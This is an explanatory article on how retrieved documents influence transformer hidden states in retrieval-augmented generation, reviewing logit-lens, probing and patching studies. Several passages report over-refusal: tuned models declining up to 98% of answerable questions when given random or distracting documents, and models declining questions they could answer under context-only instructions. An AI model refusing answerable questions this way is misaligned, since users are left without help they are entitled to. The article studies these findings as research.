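# Locating Retrieved Context in a Transformer's Hidden States During Answer Generation

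## How a retrieved document can reach the answer inside a transformer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a language model with a search system. The search system, or retriever, finds passages relevant to the question. The software adds them to the model's prompt beside the question, and the model writes its answer from the whole prompt. The passages in the prompt are called the retrieved context. They let a model answer from a client's files or yesterday's news without retraining. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters.

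The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who joined a retriever over 21 million short chunks of Wikipedia to a text generator with 400 million parameters in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined passage and question by concatenating them. They called the generator's weights its "parametric memory", in contrast to the searchable index of passages, and later work keeps the adjective. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights with no document in the prompt, while contextual knowledge is what it can take only from the text in the prompt.

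Retrieved documents change a model's answers. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia index, and 68% of the 2018 office-holders with the 2018 index. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The model was the same throughout, so the change in accuracy came from the passages. However, the system also correctly answered 11.8% of the questions from the Natural Questions dataset for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, whether from clues in the passages or from recall.

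Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, write the arrangement as

ŷ ~ p(Y | I, q, S)

where I is the instruction, q the question, S the set of retrieved documents and ŷ the answer that the model produces. In newer agentic systems the model itself decides at run time whether to search, for what and how often, but the fetched text usually still arrives as words in a prompt. The formula leaves open what happens between S and ŷ. Two systems can give the same answer, one because a passage contained it and the other because the model would have given it anyway. To tell them apart, researchers look at the vectors that the model computes on the way.

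### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies by model; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector of several thousand numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. The vector at token position i after layer ℓ is a hidden state, written here as h(ℓ, i).

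Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each of them adds its output to the vector already there. With a position index added to the notation of Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, the rule is

h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + u(ℓ, i)

The model computes the attention output a from the states after the previous layer, and the feed-forward output u from the sum h(ℓ−1, i) + a(ℓ, i). It normalises the vectors before each computation. The model adds each output to the token's state, so the state after the last layer equals the token's initial vector plus all the attention and feed-forward outputs for that token.

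In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream and treated it as a communication channel between layers. A block's output stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do this. Content from a document can therefore be present in a hidden state at layer 12 and absent at layer 30.

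After the last layer, the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. This happens at every position, so the model predicts what follows each token of the prompt, including those in the document. Only the prediction at the last token of the prompt, or final prompt position, starts the answer, so Yeh and Li take their hidden states from there.

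### Why attention is the only way out of the document

The feed-forward block works on each position separately, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in their survey of interpretability methods. Its output at the word "city" depends on the state at "city" and on nothing else. Normalisation is just as local. That leaves attention, which consists of several units, or heads, working in parallel. The output of one head at position i is

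Σ A(i, j) · M · x(j), summed over all positions j ≤ i

where x(j) is the normalised state at position j after the previous layer, M is a fixed matrix belonging to that head, and A(i, j) is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that the head computes from the states at i and j. The weights for each i sum to 1. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

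Suppose every attention weight from a later position to the document's tokens were zero. Before the first layer, the question tokens' vectors contain nothing from the document. Each layer keeps it that way, because attention sums only over states without document content and the feed-forward block adds nothing from other positions. The final layer's vectors therefore contain nothing from the document either, so its words cannot affect the answer.

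A document's content can reach the answer indirectly. For example, a question token may pick up the content through attention in layer 8, and the final prompt position may pick it up from that question token in layer 15. The final position then depends on the document without ever attending to it.

A finding about "the hidden state" therefore means little without the layer and token position. If the document comes before the question, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the states at the document tokens. Attention in layer ℓ uses the states after layer ℓ−1, so the model does not use the document tokens' states after the last layer to generate the answer. If a researcher finds the answer only in those final states, it cannot have affected the output from there.

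The layer to examine also varies between prompts. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) reports that the layer at which the correct answer first becomes the top prediction depends on where the relevant text is in the prompt, and is later when that text is in the middle.

Some current models combine two kinds of attention. In the architecture described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), only one layer in four has full attention. The other three use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that compresses all the preceding text into a state of fixed size. According to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), a full-attention layer in the related Qwen3.5 models keeps an entry for each token position, while a Gated DeltaNet layer keeps one running matrix and a short window of recent inputs. Document content in that matrix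 has no token position of its own. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that full attention performs the lookup in such hybrids, but the linear layers help determine what it looks up. The argument above still holds for these models if "attention" covers both kinds of layer, since blocking full attention alone would leave the path through the linear layers open.

### The Space Needle in New York

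Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, needed questions whose answer in the document differed from the one the model remembered. They took facts that models tend to know, had a language model write a short context for each, and replaced the answer in the context with a similar but false one. In one example, the context puts the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle.

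One such prompt is "The Space Needle is in New York. In which city is the Space Needle? Answer:". A model that learned the tower's location in training will answer "Seattle" without the document. The document contradicts what the model learned, which is called a knowledge conflict, so the answer "New York" suggests that the model used the document. If the document had placed the tower in Seattle, the answer "Seattle" could have come from either the document or training.

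"New York" could turn up in four places.

- At the document tokens. The states at "New" and "York" contain those words from the start, simply because they are the input. The full stop after them can also hold the city. The word "Needle" in the same sentence cannot, since it stands before "New York" and the causal mask shuts it off.
- At the question tokens, for example "city" or the second "Needle". These come after the document and can take up its content through attention. To affect the first word of the answer, the content must still move on to the final prompt position.
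- At the final prompt position, here the colon after "Answer". The state at this point yields the first token of the answer, but "New York" in a middle layer may yet lose to "Seattle" in a later one.
- At answer tokens already written. Once the model has produced "New", the software appends that token to the input and runs the model again, and "York" is now an easy guess for any model of English.

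Lewis and colleagues observed something like this last case when their system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway from several passages. They measured how strongly each word depended on each passage. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had a high weight when the system produced "Sun", but the weights evened out after the first word of the title. Given "The Sun", the generator completed the title without any retrieval. An answer can therefore depend on a document for its first token and on the generator's parameters for its second.

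Published studies differ in which token positions they examine. Basu and colleagues intervene at the last position of the prompt, whereas Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, record hidden states at the first generated token and at the last token of the name that the model writes. Results for "layer 20" in the two studies are therefore measurements of different things.

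### The logit lens

The simplest way to look for "New York" at the final prompt position is the logit lens, a technique from 2020. It applies the model's output step to an earlier state:

p(ℓ, i) = softmax( W · norm( h(ℓ, i) ) )

Here W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula by writing the output as a function of h(ℓ, i) plus all later updates, then setting those updates to zero. The result is the prediction the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. At the last layer, this prediction should equal the model's real output, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks that it does on every prompt. For answers of more than one token, the same paper tracks only the first token, so for "New York" it would track "New".

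The following invented numbers show what the lens might return at the colon after "Answer" in a 32-layer model, assuming "Seattle" is a single token.

| Layer (invented example) | "New" | "Seattle" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

At layer 10, neither city stands out. By layer 20, the document's answer leads by three to one, but the model outputs "Seattle", assuming it picks the most likely token.

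Under softmax, the difference between two tokens' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The score for "New" minus the score for "Seattle" is ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.10 at layer 20 and ln(0.20/0.70) = −1.25 at layer 32, so layers 21 to 32 shift the difference by 2.35 towards "Seattle". Because the residual stream is a sum, one can divide this shift among the attention and feed-forward outputs, though normalisation makes the division approximate.

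Real cases follow this pattern. Ma and colleagues sampled 500 questions with a knowledge conflict and applied the lens to every layer. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. In 154 of these, it surfaced in the middle layers and was lost later; in the other 128, it ranked first until the last step. They concede that some changes in rank may be legitimate reasoning steps.

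How much such a count proves depends on how well the lens decodes middle layers. The method assumes that an intermediate state already has the format that the output step expects. Belrose and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two older open models, the token with the highest score was often the input token in more than half of the layers. A lens reading of "York" at a document token in such a model would only repeat the prompt. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they also found that the lens systematically favored certain words, and its average distribution was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own at most layers. Their tuned lens addresses these problems by first passing each state through a learned linear map and an offset, fitted so that the result matches the final output as closely as possible.

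The lens can also miss information that a hidden state contains. Lincroft and colleagues show that, for a state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. When they moved that state into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". A low rank for "New" at layer 10 in the example therefore does not prove that the document's content has not arrived.

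### Present, decodable, used

"The model has the document's answer in its hidden state" can mean three things, each of which requires different evidence. The information may be present, meaning that the state at a given layer and position depends on which city the document contains. It may be decodable, so that a simple classifier can predict the city from that state. Or the model may use it, so that the answer depends on that information at that layer and position.

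- For presence, one runs the model with and without the document, or with another city in it, and compares the states.
- For decodability, one trains a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, on hidden states from many prompts and tests it on new ones.
- For use, one changes the computation, either by replacing a state with one from another run (activation patching) or by stopping one position from attending to another (attention knockout), and measures what happens to the answer.

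If information is decodable at some place in the model, or the model uses it there, it must be present there. Presence does not guarantee decodability or use, and neither of those guarantees the other. A state can change because the document made the prompt longer or shifted its topic, without carrying the name of the city. The model may also use information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The logit lens is a test of decodability that uses the model's own output layer instead of a trained classifier. It involves no intervention, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as correlational rather than causal.

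Decoding information from a hidden state does not establish that the model uses it to answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture and asked for a one-word reply to a question such as whether it contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene with close to perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects in the background, which the models did not need to answer a question about the sphere. If text behaves the same way, a probe that finds "New York" in a hidden state may have found information that the model carries along but does not need for its answer.

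Zhang and colleagues rank the methods similarly, rating the causal evidence from probing as weak and that from interventions as strong. They add that interventions take a lot of computation and can introduce artefacts. A state transplanted from another prompt may be one that the model would never reach by itself, in which case the experiment shows only how the model responds to an artificial situation.

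### Faithful, true, and from which source

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied documents, whether or not those documents are true. In the running example, "New York" is faithful even though it is false, and the correct answer, "Seattle", is unfaithful.

Contributive attribution identifies the source that caused an answer, rather than one that merely supports it. Brink and colleagues frame it as a choice between contextual and parametric knowledge. It also differs from factual correctness. If an unaltered document contains "Seattle" and the model correctly answers "Seattle", the model may have taken the answer from the document or from its weights. A link to the document would not show which, since the document supports the answer in both cases.

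The table adds a case in which the model picks the wrong city out of the right document.

| City of the tower in the document | Answer | Faithful? | True? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | New York | yes | no | document |
| New York | Seattle | no | yes | weights |
| Seattle | Seattle | yes | yes | either one |
| Seattle, with Portland in another sentence | Portland, copied from that sentence | no | no | document |

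Brink and colleagues open with a chatbot that promises an airline passenger a refund under a rule that never existed, based on a case in which Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's misinformation. The chatbot's operator would want to know whether the model misread a policy page or ignored it, because making the model rely more on its documents is the right fix only if it ignored the page. In the researchers' tests, error rates rose by up to 70% when the model answered from the wrong source, but answers from the right source could also be wrong.

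## Comparing hidden states with and without retrieved documents

Yeh and Li compared hidden states with and without documents for three models and four datasets, using documents that ranged from useful to irrelevant. They concluded that a model's late layers favour its parametric knowledge over the retrieved text. Their measurements show when and how far the states move, but only weakly support that conclusion.

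### Questions, documents and models

Yeh and Li sampled 200 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA has questions from quiz websites, Natural Questions (NQ) has real Google searches, PopQA has questions about little-known people and things, and StrategyQA has yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. The models were Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B, all open models from 2025.

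For each question, a retriever fetched 20 passages of 256 words from a database of 1.4 trillion tokens, and GPT-5 then labelled them. A relevant document contains the answer or directly supports it. A distracting document resembles the question but does not support the answer. Random documents are passages retrieved for a different question. One question was who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. The relevant passage names Jimi Hendrix, the distracting one advertises a podcast episode about the festival without mentioning him, and the random one is about the casting of films from 1961.

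A question counted as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly without any document, and hard otherwise. The split therefore varies by model and dataset. Gemma had 150 easy and 50 hard questions on TriviaQA, but 66 easy and 134 hard ones on PopQA.

Most of the prompts contained one document or none. In a second set, each prompt contained four documents in random order, one relevant and the other three either all distracting or all random. The researchers kept each run's hidden states at the final prompt position.

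### Measuring a shift

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. Yeh and Li computed it between the hidden state with a document and the state without one, so a low value means a large shift in direction.

They also plotted the states with principal component analysis (PCA), since a hidden state has thousands of coordinates, too many to draw. PCA finds the direction in which a set of states varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting each state by its first two components gives a two-dimensional plot in which states appear close together if they are similar along those two directions, even if they differ along others.

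Cosine similarity has a comparable weakness. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate it in transformers, most of all in the final layers. In two layers of XLNet, an older model, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the expected similarity between random tokens, so a change in any other dimension would hardly affect the score. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that measures based on ranks or absolute differences beat cosine similarity on models whose vectors cluster together, because a few large coordinates cannot dominate these measures.

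### Random documents and refusals

Yeh and Li found that adding a random document moved the last-layer hidden state far from the state without a document, even though the random document contributed nothing to the answer. The shift was often larger than with a relevant or distracting document. Models were also much more likely to refuse to answer when the shift was large.

The table gives results for Gemma on TriviaQA before and after instruction tuning, which further trains a base model to follow requests. The table omits only wrong answers.

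| Document | Questions | Base: correct | Base: refused | Tuned: correct | Tuned: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | easy | 92.4% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 3.1% |
| Relevant | hard | 52.5% | 11.9% | 65.2% | 7.0% |
| Distracting | easy | 79.5% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| Distracting | hard | 14.8% | 12.8% | 0.7% | 74.2% |
| Random | easy | 89.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 97.6% |
| Random | hard | 15.6% | 19.0% | 0% | 98.1% |

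When given a random document, the tuned model refused 97.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without a document. The base model refused only 3.8% of the easy questions, and the large shift mostly disappeared in its plots. The effect varies between models and datasets. With random documents, tuned Llama4 refused 58.8% of its easy questions on TriviaQA but 98.8% on PopQA.

Yeh and Li infer that models recognise useless context internally and switch to a refusal mode, but part of the link between shift and refusal follows from where they measured the shift. The last layer's state at the final prompt position produces the first token of the reply, so a refusal that begins "The provided text" requires a different state from an answer that begins "Jimi", regardless of why the model refuses.

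Earlier layers provide better evidence. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, recorded states just before the answer for questions that a passage did or did not answer. At each layer and position, they subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean state (unanswerable) − mean state (answerable)

They then added each candidate v to the states of new prompts and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". The best layers were near the middle of the models. When enough of this vector was added, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B refused in about 96% of cases, and removing the direction made them answer even when the passage was insufficient. The direction therefore affects refusals, which a correlation between distance and refusal could not establish. The shift Yeh and Li measured in the last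 layer may be in a different direction.

The instructions in the prompt also matter. Yeh and Li print the prompts for their two automatic judges but not the prompt they used to generate the answers. If the models were told to use only the documents, a model that refused when given a random document was following instructions. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found in *DeclineCraft* that telling models to answer only from the context makes them decline many questions they could have answered.

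Their own test allowed models to use both the documents and their memory. It included 300 questions about Minecraft features added after the date of the retrieval database, so the model should admit that it lacked the answer. Retrieving five passages raised the average rate of such admissions from 17.1% to 56.4%, and the increase was significant in 38 of 40 combinations of model and settings. The rate rose from 14.0% to 71.3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 6.0% to 83.3% for the newer Gemma 4 31B. For Qwen3-Next 80B, which often asserted that the feature did not exist, it rose only from 8.7% to 13.0%. Insufficient documents thus make most models admit ignorance more often, even when the prompt allows them to answer from memory, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

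### Relevant documents, alone and among others

Relevant documents shifted the last-layer states much less. For easy questions, Yeh and Li interpret this as a sign that the document supports the answer the model would have given anyway and makes the model more confident. They tested this on questions that a model answered correctly both with and without a relevant document, comparing the average log-probability per token of the two answers. Their interpretation fits two of the four datasets well. Confidence rose significantly for all three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, but only for Llama4 on PopQA and for none on NQ.

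For hard questions, they interpret the small shift as a failure. They think the document's signal is often too weak to alter the state, and they point out that base Gemma still answered 35.6% of the hard TriviaQA questions incorrectly with a relevant document. They add that tuned models sometimes make more errors with relevant documents than with distracting ones. On these questions, tuned Gemma's error rate was 27.8% with relevant documents and 25.1% with distracting ones, but it refused about three quarters of the questions when it had a distracting document. When it did answer, it was wrong 97% of the time with distracting documents and 30% of the time with relevant ones.

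When the prompt contained a relevant document, adding three useless ones also left the hidden state largely unchanged. On easy TriviaQA questions, Gemma's accuracy was 90.4% with the relevant document alone, 82.6% with three distracting documents added and 87.7% with three random ones added. A linear probe trained to distinguish the hidden states for the relevant document alone from those for the mixture with distracting documents reached only 66% accuracy on TriviaQA.

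This anchoring has exceptions. On StrategyQA, the same probe was right 98% of the time for Gemma and 93% for Llama4, so the distracting documents did clearly affect the hidden states. Gemma's accuracy on hard StrategyQA questions fell from 44.3% to 27.9% with those documents present. Yeh and Li describe the results with all 20 retrieved passages, unfiltered, as comparable to those with only a relevant document. That is true of most easy questions, but Llama4's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.8% on the hard TriviaQA questions.

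### From layer to layer

In Llama4 on TriviaQA, the hidden states for random, distracting and relevant documents largely overlapped at layer 12. By layer 23, the states for random documents had formed a separate cluster. Those for relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. Yeh and Li conclude that a model can detect an off-topic document early but needs more processing to distinguish real evidence from a distracting document that resembles it.

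The states without a document were far from all the others in the early layers. After layer 35, the states with relevant documents moved towards those without a document, and by layer 46 the two groups were close together. Yeh and Li found the same convergence in base models, so instruction tuning does not explain it. They attribute it to parametric knowledge becoming more dominant in late layers, which they say limits how much retrieval helps with hard questions.

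Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *LFD*, had reached a similar view with a tighter comparison, deleting only the text that contained the answer rather than the whole document. They used Llama2-7B (32 layers) on NQ and compared the feed-forward outputs at the final prompt position. The cosine similarity stayed fairly high up to layer 14, declined from layer 15 to layer 26, and recovered by up to 0.1 in the last six layers. Attention to the answer text, measured separately, mattered most at layer 21 and less afterwards.

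Sun and colleagues describe the last layers as using parametric knowledge, but they also suggest that these layers may be processing document content the model has already captured. The second explanation fits the structure of the residual stream. If late blocks add similar vectors in the runs with and without documents, the difference made by layers 15 to 26 remains in the sum unless something cancels it.

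Layer Fused Decoding, the proposed remedy, adds an earlier layer's logit-lens prediction to the final layer's. This should help considerably if late layers often discard the right answer. On NQ, accuracy rose only from 57.5% to 59.5% for Llama2-7B and from 73.2% to 73.8% for the newer Qwen3-8B. Picking the earlier layer at random raised accuracy almost as much, to 59.3% and 73.6%. But DeepSeek-7B improved by almost 17 percentage points on one dataset of multi-step questions, so some models may lose useful content in their late layers on some tasks.

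### Whether late layers favour parametric knowledge

The hard questions are a direct test of Yeh and Li's claim because, by definition, the model gets all of them wrong without a document. With a relevant document, tuned Gemma answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly, although its last-layer states had hardly moved in the plot. For PopQA, the figures were 70.5% for Gemma, 79.8% for Llama4 and 81.0% for Qwen3-Next. If the late layers had restored what the model would have said without the document, these answers would have stayed wrong.

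The Gemma figure comes from only 50 questions, and a document might also help a model recall something it learned in training. The base model is a useful control because it seldom refuses to answer. It answered 15.6% of the hard questions correctly with a random document and 52.5% with a relevant one. Most of its correct answers therefore depended on what the document contained. Interventions on hidden states also indicate that models rely on the document when it contains the answer.

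A small shift in a hidden state can change an answer. Suppose that the last-layer state for the Space Needle question has just three coordinates. The first is the same for every prompt, the second rises when the model is about to refuse, and the third is the score for "New" minus the score for "Seattle".

| Prompt (invented example) | Shared | Refusal | "New" minus "Seattle" | Cosine with the first row | Reply |
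|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 100 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Seattle |
| Document with New York | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.9998 | New York |
| Random document | 100 | 50 | −1 | 0.89 | refusal |

The document with New York changes the answer but lowers the cosine similarity by only 0.0002. The random document moves the state 25 times as far, and the model gives no answer. In a PCA of these three states, the first component would follow the refusal coordinate and account for over 99% of the variance, so the first two prompts would look almost identical on the plot.

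*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input perfectly, one simple and one complex. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complex one about 5%. The first principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and almost no trace of the complex one. Cosine similarity had much the same bias toward the simple feature. The share of variance a feature explains is therefore a poor guide to its importance for the output.

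Yeh and Li's own appendix shows that the overlap in their plots is incomplete. They reduced the states to 16 principal components, scaled them to unit length and trained linear probes to tell two kinds of prompt apart. In the last layer, the probes could still separate prompts with no document from prompts with a relevant one, with accuracies such as 100% on TriviaQA and 95% on NQ. Yeh and Li acknowledge this but stress how close the states are. Their measure of closeness is the average distance from a state x to the probe's decision boundary,

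d = mean of |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where w and b are the weights and the offset that the probe learned.

| Model and dataset | Relevant, middle layer | Relevant, last layer | Random, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Gemma, StrategyQA | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Llama4, TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Llama4, StrategyQA | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Next, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
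| Qwen3-Next, StrategyQA | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Each number measures the separation from prompts without a document. The distance for relevant documents shrinks between the middle and the last layer but does not vanish, and for Llama4 on StrategyQA it barely changes. Even 0.31 is a sizeable distance. If the two groups are equally large and the probe classifies every state correctly, the group averages are 2 × 0.31 = 0.62 apart along the probe's direction, while two unit vectors can differ by at most 2.

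These probes did not treat easy and hard questions separately, which would be needed to support the claim about hard questions. In all three models, the last-layer distance for relevant documents is larger on PopQA than on the other datasets (0.41 for Gemma, 0.53 for Llama4 and 0.31 for Qwen3-Next). Most PopQA questions are hard for Gemma and Llama4, which is consistent with documents shifting the state more when the model lacks the answer. But only 48 of the 200 are hard for Qwen3-Next, so something else about the dataset may be responsible.

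The probes also cannot show that a state contains the answer, because prompt length alone might separate the two groups. Distances and plots show that a state changed and at which layer the change is visible, but not what the state represents.

A simpler explanation of the late convergence is that late states mostly reflect the reply the model is about to give. With a relevant document or no document, the model is usually about to name something or to say yes or no. With a random document, a tuned model is about to refuse. This would put the states for relevant documents near the no-document states and the states for random documents far away. It would also explain why the random shift largely disappears in base models, which go on answering. *Stable-RAG* (2026), a study of how the order of retrieved documents affects answers, supports this explanation. In its PCA plots, states leading to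 different answers are mixed in the shallow layers and form increasingly separate clusters by final answer in the deeper layers. Each plot covers a single question, so the plots illustrate the pattern but don't measure it. If the explanation is right, closeness in the last layer is weak evidence of whether an answer came from the document or from the weights.

### Only one token position

The main limitation Yeh and Li name is that their study covers only the last token of the prompt. Using only this token allows a clean comparison between prompts but misses what happens within the documents and during the rest of the reply. For an answer such as "New York", their measurements stop before the model produces "New".

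The layer numbers also apply only to the end of the prompt. In Llama4, the effect of a random document becomes visible there at roughly layer 23, but the model may have computed the mismatch between document and question earlier, at the question tokens.

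## Classifiers that tell whether an answer came from the document or from memory

Yeh and Li's probes distinguished prompts with a document from prompts without one. Brink and colleagues trained probes for a harder task. Every training prompt contains a passage, and the probe has to tell whether the model took its answer from the passage or from its weights. The probes get most cases right, but they may not be detecting the source itself, because in the training data the source coincides with other properties that a hidden state may also encode.

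### How to train a probe

Early probing work on language models dealt with grammar. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how researchers trained a separate classifier to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the model's activations, then tested it on new words. The same procedure works for predicting whether an answer came from the document or from memory.

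1. Collect prompts with a known label, for example y = 1 if the answer came from the weights and y = 0 if it came from the document.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
3. Rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training prompts, so that a few large coordinates do not dominate. Call the result x.
4. Fit a logistic regression, p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.
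5. Measure how well p predicts the labels of prompts that played no part in the training.

Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b that minimise

−mean[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The first term is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The second penalises large weights, since a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise memorise its training examples. In an invented two-coordinate example, let w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and x = (0.9, 0.3). The sum is then 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0 and p is 0.73, so the probe would label the answer as coming from memory.

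The test is fair only if the test prompts are independent of the training prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which applies probes to reasoning steps, keeps all states from one question in the same split because they are strongly correlated. Brink and colleagues likewise keep all prompts from one Wikipedia article in the same split. The layer should also be chosen on separate data, because the best test score among 32 layers is partly due to luck. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a separate development set for this.

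The other control is a text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the words of the prompt but no hidden states. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence of anything the model computed. Another check, used in some audits of detectors, is to give a classifier only the answer.

### Prompts that leave the model one source

To build their dataset, AttriWiki, Brink and colleagues started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini pick up to three names from each passage. They then tested in three ways whether the model under study could produce each name without having seen it in the passage. For Henry III in a passage on the Battle of Evesham, for example, they asked the model who was king of England during the battle. They also had it complete a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the king's name and the other supplies it, and continue the passage from just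 before the name. They counted a name as known if the model produced it in any of the three tests, which it did for about half of the names.

For a known name, GPT-4o-mini removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model could produce it only from its weights. For an unknown name, GPT-4o-mini left the name in and removed a different one, so that both kinds of passage were edited in the same way. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named". This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

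The Space Needle prompt sets up two possible answers and shows which one the model outputs. An AttriWiki passage about the tower would not mention Seattle, so the model would have to recall it. Brink and colleagues avoid knowledge conflicts because a probe trained on them might learn how a model resolves contradictions instead of where its answers come from. However, the label "memory" applies only to the missing name. The rest of the passage contains clues that help the model recall it, so even these answers depend partly on the document.

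The researchers recorded hidden states at the first generated token and at the last token of the name. The first generated token was almost always the first token of the name. Both states therefore come from after the model has begun its answer, unlike the states at the final prompt position.

### Last layer or all layers

They compared three classifiers. The simplest, Final-LR, is a logistic regression on the state h(L) after the last layer. Layer-LR first blends the states of all layers,

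h̄ = Σ α(ℓ) · h(ℓ), summed over all layers ℓ

and applies a logistic regression to the blend. The weights α(ℓ) are positive and sum to 1, and training sets them together with w and b. Layer-MLP replaces the logistic regression with a small neural network:

p = σ( w₂ · GELU(W₁ h̄) + b )

Here W₁ reduces the blended state to 64 numbers, and GELU is a nonlinear function that lets the classifier respond to combinations of features. Layer-MLP can also set many of its layer weights to exactly zero.

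The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "memory" and "document" labels. For each label, F1 equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and R is the share of that label's true cases that the probe identifies.

| Model | Token | Final-LR | Layer-LR | Layer-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | first generated | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.922 |
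| Mistral-7B | first generated | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | first generated | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | end of name | 0.854 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Mistral-7B | end of name | 0.904 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | end of name | 0.867 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

The text-only baselines scored between 0.65 and 0.67, whether they used word counts or the embeddings of another language model. They exceed chance because passages with unknown names have more terms like "born in" and "towns", while passages with known names have more words for countries and nationalities. The hidden states clearly add information beyond these differences in vocabulary.

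Layer-LR beats Final-LR by about 8 points at the first generated token. This fits the previous section's explanation that the last layer mostly reflects the next token. But the comparison includes no probe on a single middle layer, so the gain may come from using better layers rather than from combining several. The largest weights at that token were at layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen. These peaks are only a rough guide to where the signal arises, because the residual stream carries it to later layers.

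### Other properties the probe might detect

In AttriWiki, every "memory" example uses a name that the model knows but the prompt omits, while every "document" example uses a name that the model doesn't know but the prompt includes. A probe could score highly by detecting whether the model knows the name or whether the name is in the prompt, without detecting which source the model used.

Both shortcuts are plausible. Models do encode how familiar an entity is. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers altered a model's representation of familiarity, which changed its attention and its answers. The text-only baselines could not check whether the name was in the prompt, because they saw the passages but not the answer. A simple search for the answer in the passage would label nearly all of AttriWiki correctly, apart from the 10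 to 12% of completions that matched the name in meaning but not word for word.

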